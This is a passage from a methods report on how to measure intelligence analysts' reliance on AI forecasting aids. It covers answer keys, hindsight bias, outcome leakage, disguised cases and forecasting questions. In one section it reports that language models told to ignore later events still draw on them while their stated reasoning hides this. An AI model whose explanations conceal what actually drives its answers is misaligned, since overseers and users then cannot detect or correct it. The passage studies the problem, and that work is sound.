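| Rejects an aid that says "unlikely" | Appropriate rejection | Under-reliance |
| Follows an aid that says "likely" | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Rejects an aid that says "likely" | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

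The same happens with percentages. If an analyst starts at 40 percent, sees an estimate of 10 percent and moves to 15, their Brier score worsens from 0.36 to 0.72 because the missiles came. But if the evidence supported 10 percent, the same move improves their expected score from 0.18 to 0.09.

A move improves the expected score whenever it brings the estimate closer to the probability the evidence supported. For this analyst, the researcher therefore only needs to know whether that probability was above or below 27.5 percent, halfway between 40 and 15.

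The documents leave room for doubt on both sides of that line. The conclusion about missiles describes a submarine base as more likely but doesn't state how likely either was. Kent recalled the estimate's wording as "highly unlikely", while a summary in the State Department's *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* uses only "unlikely". On the scale that US agencies use today, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent.

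Kent was also defending his own work. He wrote that the board had considered long-range missiles but had not argued that the Soviets might see them as an even stronger deterrent to an American attack. That argument would have supported McCone's view that the Soviets might take the risk. He argued that the crisis partly vindicated the board, because the United States reacted as strongly as the board had expected. But the board's task was to predict what the Soviets would do, and being right about the American reaction did not make that prediction correct.

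If informed people could defend any probability from 5 to 35 percent, the researcher cannot score the move from 40 to 15 percent against the evidence, because the midpoint, 27.5, falls within that range. A move from 80 to 50 percent has a midpoint of 65, well outside the range, so the researcher can count it as an improvement. Reporting both keys also shows readers how many results depend on the choice of key.

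### Hindsight in the people who set the key

Whoever decides what the Cuban evidence supported will probably know that the missiles were there. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgments.

Israeli students read roughly 150-word descriptions of four real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read that one of four possible outcomes had happened, which was false for three of them. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Students who read that the British had won gave that outcome 57 percent on average, compared with 34 percent among those who read no outcome. Across all the events, naming an outcome raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points.

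In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, students estimated how other, uninformed students had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. Telling an expert to ignore what happened in October 1962 is therefore unlikely to be enough. An expert who would have put the probability of missiles at 20 percent without knowing the outcome might put it at 30, and the analyst's move from 40 to 15 would then count as a mistake.

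FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, records one successful replication of this work and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people were told to ignore the outcome. Hindsight bias is a good reason to take precautions, but subtracting 10 points from every expert's estimate would be a mistake.

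Knowing the outcome can also affect which documents go into the file. Fischhoff's students rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.8 among students who had read of a British victory and 4.1 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory. A researcher who picks "relevant" reports will probably favour those that point to the known outcome. Drawing reports at random within each week and type of source avoids this. People who do not know the case can then judge what the sample supported.

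Fischhoff looked for events familiar enough for students to judge sensibly but obscure enough that they would not know the ending. Almost any intelligence analyst would know how the Cuba case ended, so it works better as an illustration than as a test item. The researcher doesn't have to pretend that an obscure case is current. Fischhoff reports five other experiments in which placing an event in the past or the future made no difference to how likely people thought its outcomes were.

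### A real event with no settled answer

An official finding is not always a reliable answer key. In April 1989 an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa killed 47 sailors, and the Navy concluded that one of them, Clayton Hartwig, had caused it deliberately. Poythress, Otto and colleagues, in *APA's expert panel in the congressional review of the USS Iowa incident*, report that a House of Representatives committee strongly criticised this conclusion, partly because of a review by 12 psychologists. A study that used the Navy's finding as its answer key would have marked analysts wrong for doubting it.

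In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) at MITRE, a US research organisation, based an experiment on the explosion. Nobody had conclusively established the cause, so they could choose evidence for three possible explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, friction had caused a spark, or Hartwig had planted a device. Twenty-four MITRE employees, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, read 60 items of evidence in four rounds. After each round they divided 100 points among the explanations. Half the participants used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the method from the tribes experiment.

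The first 30 items favoured ramming and sabotage, but the full set favoured friction, according to the researchers' ratings. Most participants did not come to favour friction. After the last round, it averaged 32 points with ACH and 29 without it, behind ramming at 36 and 43. Participants also gave more weight to new evidence when it supported an explanation they already preferred (r = 0.31). ACH reduced this correlation from 0.77 to 0.19 among people without intelligence experience, but had no measurable effect among those with experience. These comparisons are based on groups of five and seven people.

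The researchers' ratings are the only basis for judging whether participants were wrong about friction. Cheikes and colleagues acknowledge that participants disagreed with those ratings and may have responded sensibly to the evidence as they saw it. Ratings from a panel that had no part in choosing the evidence, like the one in an experiment on the chemical attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria, would be more convincing.

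The experiment had no AI aid, but it suggests that studies using one should show every analyst the advice at the same point in the file. If an aid names a cause after 15 items, analysts who accept it may interpret the next 45 as supporting that cause.

### Aids that have already seen the outcome

A language model's training data probably includes many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis. Given the file of 19 September, the model may predict missiles because it learned the outcome from its training data, even if the file gives little support for that prediction. Researchers who test forecasting systems on past events call this leakage.

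Telling the model to ignore everything after the file date may not stop it from using what it knows about later events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models with about 470 resolved questions from forecasting tournaments. The models scored much better on questions that had resolved before their training ended than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48 percent of that gap. It closed 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, compared with 91 percent on business. The models' written reasoning made no reference to later events in more than 98 percent of cases, so neither a researcher nor an analyst could expect to detect leakage by reading the aid's explanation.

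Part of that gap may come from background knowledge rather than remembered answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that models know more about the period just before their training ended, which helps them with questions from around that time. They ran the usual before-and-after check on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after training, and four still appeared contaminated. This distinction matters a great deal for measuring forecasting skill, but less for a rebuilt file, where anything the model learned after the file date is hindsight.

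Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull from the honest estimate towards the outcome:

leaked estimate = (1 − *w*) × honest estimate + *w* × outcome

Here *w* runs from 0, for no leakage, to 1, for complete recall. Leakage multiplies the Brier score by (1 − *w*)², so a *w* of one half cuts the score by three quarters. In the Cuban case, an estimate of 10 percent made without leakage would score 0.81. With *w* at one half, the estimate becomes 55 percent and the score falls to 0.20. Under this model of leakage, the score improves most when the outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well, as is true of most famous intelligence failures.

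An analyst who follows the aid's leaked 55 percent scores better against the outcome, so a researcher would count this as appropriate reliance. On a live question with equally thin evidence, the aid would have given 10 percent. If the researcher instead scores analysts against what the file supported, following the 55 percent counts as over-reliance, and an analyst who rejects it because nothing in the file justifies it gets credit.

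Leakage can also reverse a study's main finding. Suppose analysts follow an aid in 70 percent of disagreements but can't tell its good advice from its bad. The aid is right in 60 percent of disagreements on live questions, but in 90 percent on past cases because it has memorized many of the outcomes.

| In 40 disagreement cases | Past cases, with leakage | Live questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 36 | 24 |
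| Correct advice rejected | About 11 | About 7 |
| Wrong advice followed | About 3 | About 11 |

The analysts behave the same way in both columns. An agency would conclude from the past cases that its main problem was under-reliance, and might encourage analysts to trust the aid more. But on live questions, analysts already make more errors by accepting wrong advice than by rejecting correct advice. The over-reliance rate in the past cases would also be based on only four pieces of wrong advice.

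Web search can also leak later information to an aid, even with a date filter. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only later. In a past-case study, the aid should search only the rebuilt file.

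### Whether disguise defeats recall

Changing the names is the most common defence, but for text it often fails. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) removed company names from 400 sets of news items and asked models to pick the right company from four similar ones. Commercial models were right in 62 to 74 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for guessing from the amount of news alone. A drug approval or a number of shops can identify a company as surely as its name. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "the 44th President of the world's most powerful country". Similarly, the Cuban missile crisis is recognisable even with the names changed, because a great power ships missiles to an island near its rival.

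Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, developed a more thorough procedure for five real events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran. They replaced every name and shifted all of an event's dates by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction, which preserved the intervals between them. They then tested whether any of three language models could identify the event. If a model named it, they rejected the event. If a model identified only the type of event, they changed more details and repeated the test. Afterwards they checked that the story still made sense.

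Restoring the real names and dates raised models' scores on probability questions by only 1.0 point out of 100. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were not relying on memory of the names. The gain would also be small if the models had recognised the disguised events anyway, since the names would then add nothing. The failed identifications make that less likely, but an event can influence a model's answers even when the model fails to name it.

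A researcher can test for such influence by changing one clue at a time. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tests AI stock trading with real names and dates, with either one hidden, and with both hidden. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), researchers gave models economic statistics from May 2021 with either the real date or a false one. All the models forecast higher growth with the real date. With the Cuban file, a researcher could move every date back five years. A large drop in the aid's estimate would suggest recall, although some of the drop could be legitimate because Soviet missiles were less advanced in 1957.

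Disguising a file can also make predictions worse, even when there is no leakage to prevent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that models predicted credit downgrades much better from original texts than from anonymised ones. Leakage did not explain the difference; anonymising the texts had removed useful names and numbers. In an intelligence file, an analyst learns much less from "the leader" than from "Khrushchev", whose past caution was the board's main argument. The researcher can restore some of the lost information with a short profile of each disguised person, written only from what analysts knew at the file date.

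Human participants also need a recognition test. After participants give their final answer, the researcher can ask them to name the event, then show them four similar events and ask which one it was. If many more than a quarter choose correctly, which is the rate expected from guessing, the disguise has failed for the group, even if few could name the event unprompted. Participants who recognised the case should be analysed separately.

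### Models trained only on earlier text

A more radical solution is to use an aid whose training data ends before the outcome. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained a new model from scratch for each yearly cutoff and found that later knowledge inflated apparent success at predicting share prices from headlines. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found only a modest effect on a similar task and concluded that its size depends on the model and the application. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced models with fixed training cutoffs that can hold a conversation, which an aid for analysts would usually need to do.

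An earlier cutoff leaves less text for training. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from 1700 to 1913. It got 43 percent on a set of school science questions, compared with 77 percent for a smaller modern model. Text collected as old can also contain later information. Luo and colleagues report that another team's model, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly named who was US president in 1936. The closest models they mention for the Cuban case have cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, but with only 110 million parameters, these are far too small to draft an assessment.

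Analysts would have good reason to reject advice from a model this weak, so their behaviour would reveal little about how they use a modern one. Comparing a modern model with a dated one is also an imperfect check for leakage. The modern model may do better because its training data included the outcome or because it reasons better.

Recent cases are more practical. The researcher can use events that happened after the aid's release date, which Paleka and colleagues recommend as the safest cutoff because developers' stated training cutoffs are unreliable. An agency can also use resolved cases that never became public, as long as the developer did not train the aid on the agency's files. If the study is about analysts rather than a particular aid, the researcher can write the advice in advance and set how often it is wrong.

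### Which cases reach the researcher

Governments usually release files late and incompletely. An internal CIA (1962) study of how the agency handled the Cuban build-up, revised that November, carries a release stamp from May 2023. McCone's cable still has deletions in its heading. Agencies tend to protect intercepts and human sources longest, so a rebuilt file may lack the evidence that mattered most. The file's answer key should reflect what the surviving documents supported, even if analysts at the time had reason to think otherwise.

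Failures also attract more investigations, histories and requests for release than routine successes do. Kent's office produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, and he maintained that hundreds had correctly predicted what other governments would do. If the agencies' consensus was right in 85 percent of all estimates, but a researcher picked ten well-known cases, seven of them failures, an aid that reproduced the consensus would be right in only 30 percent of those cases. Analysts who distrusted the aid on principle would look wise in the study, although in ordinary work they would usually be distrusting correct judgments.

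Questions written after the event have a similar bias, because news reports favour things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that such questions are often so specific that nobody would have asked them in advance. A researcher can instead draw cases at random from a complete list of one period's estimates, including those after which nothing dramatic happened, and take the questions from the estimates themselves. The Cuban estimate contains several such questions, because the board also considered bombers and a submarine base.

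However, several questions about one case provide less information than the same number of questions about separate cases. Wang and colleagues asked more than 25,000 probability questions, but about only five events. The same two models differed by 21 points on predicting dates for one event and by less than 3 for another. If answers to questions about the same case have a correlation of 0.5, then 30 questions from six cases carry about as much information as ten independent questions, and 30 questions from 15 cases carry about as much as 20.

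Using more cases gives each analyst more to read. MITRE's participants needed up to two hours for 60 items, so 15 cases of that length could take each analyst 30 hours. The researcher can instead give each analyst three of the cases, chosen at random, so that the study covers all 15 but takes each person about six hours.

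## Using forecasting questions that resolve

Nobody can recognise the outcome of an event that has not happened yet, and no aid can have memorised it. A researcher who asks analysts to forecast real events therefore avoids the main problems of past cases, but has to wait for the answers. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write a question with a deadline, a named source that will settle it and a rule for doubtful cases.
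2. Ask the analyst for a probability.
3. Show the aid's probability, and save a copy of everything the analyst sees.
4. Ask for a final probability in the same sitting. If a week passes, the analyst may revise because of the news and not because of the aid.
5. Wait for the question to resolve. Until then, keep the forecasts from officials who could act on them and change the outcome.
6. Score the analyst's two probabilities and the aid's against the outcome.

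### Writing a question that will resolve

The question "Will the armed group attack the border post this month?" is too vague to score. A better version is "Will the armed group kill or injure a soldier at the border post between 1 and 30 June, according to the army's incident log as it stands on 14 July?" The resolution rule should also cover how to score the question if nobody claims an attack or if the army abandons the post.

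Most experience with such questions comes from tournaments run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of ODNI. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes a question about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China, defined as at least 20 infected people and five casualties. Even this definition is ambiguous, because "casualties" can mean deaths or everyone harmed.

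*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed example, about the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019. The rule names a famine-monitoring network's data file, lists the fields to read and requires a weekly check until the figure appears. It doesn't cover cases where the figure never appears or is later revised. Benjamin and colleagues found that some sources, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, revise past figures when they update their data. A rule should therefore specify either the first published figure or the figure shown on a fixed date.

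People can dispute how a question should resolve even when everyone can see what happened. In 2025 the prediction market Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July, with the answer to be based on credible reporting. In June Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers that several news outlets called a suit. Traders disputed the result, and the market eventually settled on "no". A forecaster who had given "yes" a 20 percent chance would have had a Brier score of 0.04 under that ruling, but 0.64 if the market had settled on "yes".

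Even careful organisers have to annul some questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in a tournament in early 2026, including one that was too ambiguous to resolve. A researcher should therefore write some spare questions. Two people who have not seen the forecasts should decide how each question resolves, because the results can't be trusted if the researcher can annul a question after seeing who did badly on it.

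Conditional questions can be written so that one of the forecasts can always be scored. One IARPA question asked how likely a North Korean nuclear test was if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and how likely it was if the committee did not. One of the two conditions had to come true, so everyone who answered both parts would have one forecast that could be scored.

### One question, two possible scores

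Suppose an analyst gives an event a probability of 0.30, sees an aid's forecast of 0.70 and moves to 0.50. The weight of advice is 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 0.5. The Brier scores depend on whether the event occurs.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Aid's estimate, 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Revised estimate, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect of revising | 0.24 better | 0.16 worse |
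| Weight that would have scored best | 1 | 0 |

The analyst made the same revision in both columns. Whatever the outcome, either adopting the aid's estimate or ignoring it would have scored better than going halfway, so a partial revision will always look like a mistake when judged on a single question. A single question also can't show whether 0.70 was the right probability, because the less likely outcome sometimes happens.

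### Scoring revisions over many questions

Suppose analysts face 100 such questions, with the same three estimates each time, and the event happens in 60 of them. Revising improves the score by 0.24 in those 60 cases and worsens it by 0.16 in the other 40, for an average improvement of 0.08. The researcher can also calculate how other weights would have scored.

| Weight on the aid | Final estimate | Average Brier score |
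|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The best weight is 0.75, so these analysts relied on the aid too little. But this worsened their score by only 0.01, and they did as well as if they had copied the aid every time. Reporting only the weight would make the mistake look more serious than it was.

In a real study the estimates vary from question to question. The best single weight is then:

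best weight = sum of (aid − first estimate) × (outcome − first estimate) ÷ sum of (aid − first estimate)²

Questions on which the analyst and the aid are far apart affect the best weight most. The best weight can fall below 0 or above 1, and a researcher would normally cap it at those limits. Because the formula uses the outcomes, the best weight always scores at least as well as any other constant weight on the same questions. A fairer test is to calculate the weight on half the questions and apply it to the other half.

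Finding the best weight takes many more questions than showing that revision helped. In this example, about 25 independent questions are enough to distinguish the average improvement of 0.08 from zero. With 100 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the best weight still runs from 0.51 to 0.99, which barely excludes the analysts' 0.5. Recruiting more analysts to answer the same questions doesn't solve this, because all their forecasts are scored against the same outcomes.

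A single average can also hide poor choices about when to follow the aid. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions are about prices and 50 about coups, and the event happens in 35 of the price questions and 25 of the coup questions. The best weight is 1 for prices and 0.5 for coups. Analysts who use 0.5 throughout give the aid the right weight on coups but too little on prices. Using the best weight for each kind of question would lower the average score to 0.23, a larger improvement than using 0.75 for every question.

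### How large the tournaments were, and what rounding loses

The IARPA tournaments show that people can make many such forecasts. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. IARPA chose the questions, which stayed open for 109 days on average. Participants averaged 0.30 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, twice the range used above. Spreading probability evenly across the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

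Differences in skill also persisted. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups still differed by about half a standard deviation on the remaining questions. A researcher can therefore measure analysts' skill on a first batch of questions answered without an aid, then introduce the aid and see whether stronger and weaker analysts use it differently.

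However, participants could choose which questions to answer. In a reliance study, the researcher should assign the questions, because analysts given a choice might skip exactly the ones on which they would have needed the aid.

Analysts should also answer in numbers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) took 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions from the same series of tournaments, rounded them to match the vaguer language that analysts use, and measured how much the Brier scores worsened.

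| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven phrases, such as "likely" | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Above or below 50 percent | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters are people who ranked in the top 2 percent of a tournament. The percentages in their column are large partly because their scores were low to begin with and partly because a few questions pulled up the averages. Even for them, the median loss from ODNI's phrases was only 1.7 percent.

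Rounding distorts a measure of reliance more than it distorts a measure of accuracy. It hides moves within one of ODNI's ranges and can exaggerate small moves between them. Suppose the aid's estimate is 70 percent and an analyst moves from 44 to 46 percent, a weight of 0.08. That step crosses from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance", so if the researcher replaces each figure with the middle of its range, the recorded weight is 0.5.

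### Experiments with statistical forecasts

IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested whether people and statistical models would forecast better together. One entrant built SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), a website that offered forecasters charts of past data and, in some versions, a model's forecast. Benjamin and colleagues report on 1,085 people who forecast 398 questions between April and November 2019, 547 of them using SAGE and 538 using a separate platform without charts or models.

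The best combined forecast from SAGE scored 0.3065, about 10 percent better than the other platform's best, which scored 0.3398. Most of that difference is weak evidence about individual reliance. According to Benjamin and colleagues, a better rule for averaging the human forecasts accounted for 31 percent of it, and applying that rule to both platforms' forecasts together accounted for 97 percent. The combined pool included people who had seen the models, but it was also about twice as large.

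The comparison within SAGE is more useful because the researchers randomly assigned people to see charts alone, charts with a model's forecast, or charts with a model they could adjust. Average accuracy barely differed. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the models helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, because the cut-off for the best quarter of scores was lower with a model (−0.537 in standardised units, where lower is better) than with charts alone (−0.472). This is weak evidence because scores in the group with the model's forecast were also more spread out, which by itself would improve that cut-off even if the model had not helped skilled forecasters in particular.

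Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, used a better test of skill in an earlier tournament on the same platform. They split volunteers into a more skilled half and a less skilled half based on their accuracy on 126 other questions, for which no model forecast was available, and then estimated how much weight each half gave to the model.

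SAGE did not record a first estimate before showing the model's forecast, so Abeliuk and colleagues inferred it from people who saw only the charts. If that group averages 30 percent, the model forecasts 70 percent, and the people who see the model's forecast average 36 percent, the model's weight is (36 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30), or 0.15. Their method also uses the spread of the forecasts, because people's forecasts get closer together when they all move towards the same number.

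On average, people gave the model a weight of 0.14 and their own view 0.86. In the main regression, the more skilled half gave the model about 0.15 and the less skilled half about 0.07. Both halves gave it more weight when it supported what they already believed. The more skilled half also gave it more weight on questions where it outperformed most people, while the less skilled half showed no clear sign of this.

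An agency could use this method if asking for first estimates would disrupt normal work. But it gives a weight for a group, not for each person, and it assumes that the two groups would have made the same forecasts without the model. It also can't distinguish distrust of the model from confidence in one's own view, as Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge.

They argue that a weight of 0.14 was mostly sensible, even though it sounds like serious under-reliance, because the models were sometimes very poor. In simulations, the losses from trusting the bad forecasts more outweighed the gains from trusting the good ones more.

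### What people say they prefer and what they use

Asking analysts which kind of advice they prefer is a poor substitute for measuring how they use it. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events, received advice and could then revise their forecasts. Participants preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but in the second study they preferred a mixture of the two on both subjects. These preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them. Persuasion depended on how far the advice was from their first estimate and how confident the adviser seemed compared with them.

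*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports that participants in three earlier studies revised their forecasts only about half the time when given advice based on the combined judgments of a crowd, even though the advice would have improved their accuracy on average.

Stated preferences may matter more when people have to seek out the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants play city managers who make a forecast, can receive advice, and then make a final forecast. In one part the advice appears automatically, and in another they must enter a code within a time limit to see it. An agency whose analysts choose when to open an assistant should measure both how often they consult it and how much they change their forecasts when they do.

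Professionals may use advice less than the volunteers in most of these studies. In Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), people who made forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate.

### Experiments with language-model assistants

Unlike a statistical model that only gives a number, a language model can also give reasons for its forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how access to such an assistant affects people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities, including the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December and the value of the dollar in roubles. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, which was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another group had the same model, instructed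 to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. A control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

Average errors were 24 percent smaller with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28 percent smaller with the deliberately bad one. The difference between the two assistants could have been due to chance. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. Without it, errors were 41 percent smaller with the good assistant and 29 percent smaller with the bad one.

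When Schoenegger and colleagues put the migrant question directly to the bad assistant, its answer was 471 percent too high, yet the people who used it made slightly smaller errors on that question than the control group. These people may have filtered out the bad advice, but the study did not record forecasts before the conversations, so nobody can tell who changed their forecast or by how much. The bad assistant's direct answers were too high on all six questions, which would have helped anyone whose own guess was too low. The assistant may also have given people useful background even when its numbers were wrong.

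All 991 participants answered the same six questions, so the results may not hold for other questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, concludes that the study did not establish why the assistants helped.

A newer experiment had more varied questions but far fewer people. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), 78 people worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 used one of four language models. Each team answered ten forecasting questions drawn at random from a pool. The paper's main conclusion is that people's abilities predicted how well the teams with AI did, while the models' scores on standard tests did not.

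It also sorts the people who used AI into those who adopted the model's answer with little thought, those who used the model to check a guess, and those who reasoned back and forth with it. These categories would be useful in a study of analysts, because a final probability alone doesn't distinguish someone who agreed after careful thought from someone who copied the answer. But they can't show which style works best, because people chose their own style and more capable people may have chosen differently. Fourteen teams across four models are also too few to rule out differences between the models.

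### How machine forecasters compare with the best people

Whether analysts rely on an aid too little depends on how good it is, and machine forecasters have improved very quickly. As recently as 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues) described geopolitics as poorly suited to algorithms because the data were hard to quantify and comparable cases were hard to find.

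By July 2026 several AI systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of forecasting systems. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. On questions generated from data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The main weakness of this comparison is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since then. It planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

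From January to April 2026, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same 99 questions at the same time. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a yes-or-no question, that means they gave what happened a probability about 1 percent higher than the bots did, for example 0.607 instead of 0.600. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points, which means a probability about 22 percent higher. In the 2026 comparison, nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

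Both comparisons support the conclusion that a leading AI system is about as accurate as the best human forecasters, and probably more accurate than most analysts, on public questions that resolve within a few months. Companies have since released newer models, which may now be more accurate than the best human forecasters.

An aid can be better than an analyst and still not deserve all the weight. If neither errs consistently in one direction, the best weight depends on the typical size of the analyst's errors (*s*) and the aid's (*t*), and on the correlation between them (*r*):

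best weight on the aid = (*s*² − *rst*) ÷ (*s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*)

Here an error is the distance from the best judgment on the evidence. When the analyst and the aid are equally accurate, the best weight on the aid's judgment is 0.5. When the aid's errors are half the size of the analyst's and uncorrelated with them, the best weight is 0.8. If the correlation rises to 0.5, the best weight becomes 1, because the analyst's judgment no longer adds anything to the aid's.

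This may be why studies disagree about whether people still contribute. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was slightly less accurate than prediction markets on 1,610 questions, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the markets alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had people and models predict the success of business ventures, and adding the best human's predictions to the best model's did not improve them. In both studies the researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, so neither shows what people would have done with the AI's forecasts. Good Judgment argues for using people and AI together, but it has a commercial interest in that view because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

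These results make the older experiments a poor guide to how much reliance is right in a study of analysts. A weight of 0.14 was defensible for a simple statistical model that sometimes failed badly. Most analysts who have a current AI forecaster and only public information should probably give the forecaster more than half the weight. A researcher can check this by having the forecaster and the analysts answer a pilot set of questions separately, then applying the best-weight formula.

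### From tournament questions to intelligence questions

Tournament questions differ from much intelligence work in ways that could change how people rely on an aid, including how far ahead people have to forecast. In the data that Friedman and colleagues used, people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the researchers caution that their results do not cover forecasts several years ahead. An assessment of a country's navy in 2035 could not be scored until after the study had ended and the aid had gone out of use. A researcher can include questions that resolve after one, three and nine months to see whether reliance changes as forecasts reach further ahead, but extending that trend to ten years would be a guess.

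Forecasting tournaments also differ from intelligence work in the information available to the person and the AI. An AI forecaster and a tournament participant read much the same news. An analyst may have an intercepted order that the aid has never seen, and ignoring the aid could then be entirely reasonable. An aid on a classified network, however, may have read far more reporting than the analyst. Accuracy on public questions doesn't show how much weight either aid deserves. An agency could run the same procedure on its own network, using questions that its later reporting will resolve, such as whether a named unit will leave its barracks by a certain date.

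Friedman and colleagues point out that their forecasts concerned only future events, while analysts also judge present and past facts. Researchers can sometimes ask about an observable event linked to a hidden fact. For example, if they want to study judgments about whether a country is enriching uranium at a secret site, they could ask whether international inspectors will report undeclared enrichment there by 31 December. But the site may exist and the inspectors may miss it. An aid can estimate how often inspectors report such things even if it is poor at detecting concealment, so an analyst could be right to follow its forecast of the inspectors' report but wrong to follow its judgment about whether the country is enriching uranium there.

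Judgments about causes are similarly hard to resolve. If a president dismisses the head of the army, analysts may have to judge whether the reason was a plot or a quarrel about money. Arrests of other officers in the next three months are more likely if it was a plot, and analysts can forecast those arrests. But a president can also arrest officers over money, so the outcome would be evidence about the cause without settling it, and only the forecast of arrests can go into the reliance score.

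Tournaments also tend to show participants what other people think. One of the groups that Mellers and colleagues studied saw the distribution of the crowd's forecasts, and SAGE displayed a consensus chart and other users' comments. This can improve accuracy, but the researcher then can't isolate reliance on the aid. If an analyst starts at 30 percent, sees an aid at 70 and a crowd at 50, and finishes at 50, the analyst may have moved halfway toward the aid's forecast or copied the crowd. The researcher should hide other people's forecasts until the analyst has given a final answer, or show them only to a randomly chosen group.

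An aid with web access may also find a prediction market on the same question and repeat its price as a forecast, so the aid's accuracy would partly reflect the market's. An analyst's own questions rarely have a market. Comparing the aid's accuracy on public questions with its accuracy on unpublished ones would show how much it depends on other people's forecasts.

Many of the questions analysts care about can't be given a clear resolution rule, and even among those that can, scoring only the ones that resolve can bias the results. Before choosing this method, a researcher could take 50 recent judgments from an agency's reports and try to turn each into a question with a deadline, a source and a resolution rule. If only 15 can be converted without losing their meaning, the study will measure reliance only on judgments like those, and the other 35 will need another method.

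## Having experts decide what the right judgment was

A panel of experts can score many of the judgments that can't become forecasting questions. The panel reads the evidence on each judgment and decides what an analyst should have concluded. The researcher then uses the panel's verdict as a proxy label for the outcome when counting over- and under-reliance.

Medical researchers often have a panel of experts decide whether a patient has a disease when no single test can establish it, so most of the evidence on how panels go wrong comes from medicine. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, reviewed 318 studies that used such panels, published between 2012 and 2022. In 97 of them, researchers used the panel to test software, such as an AI system.

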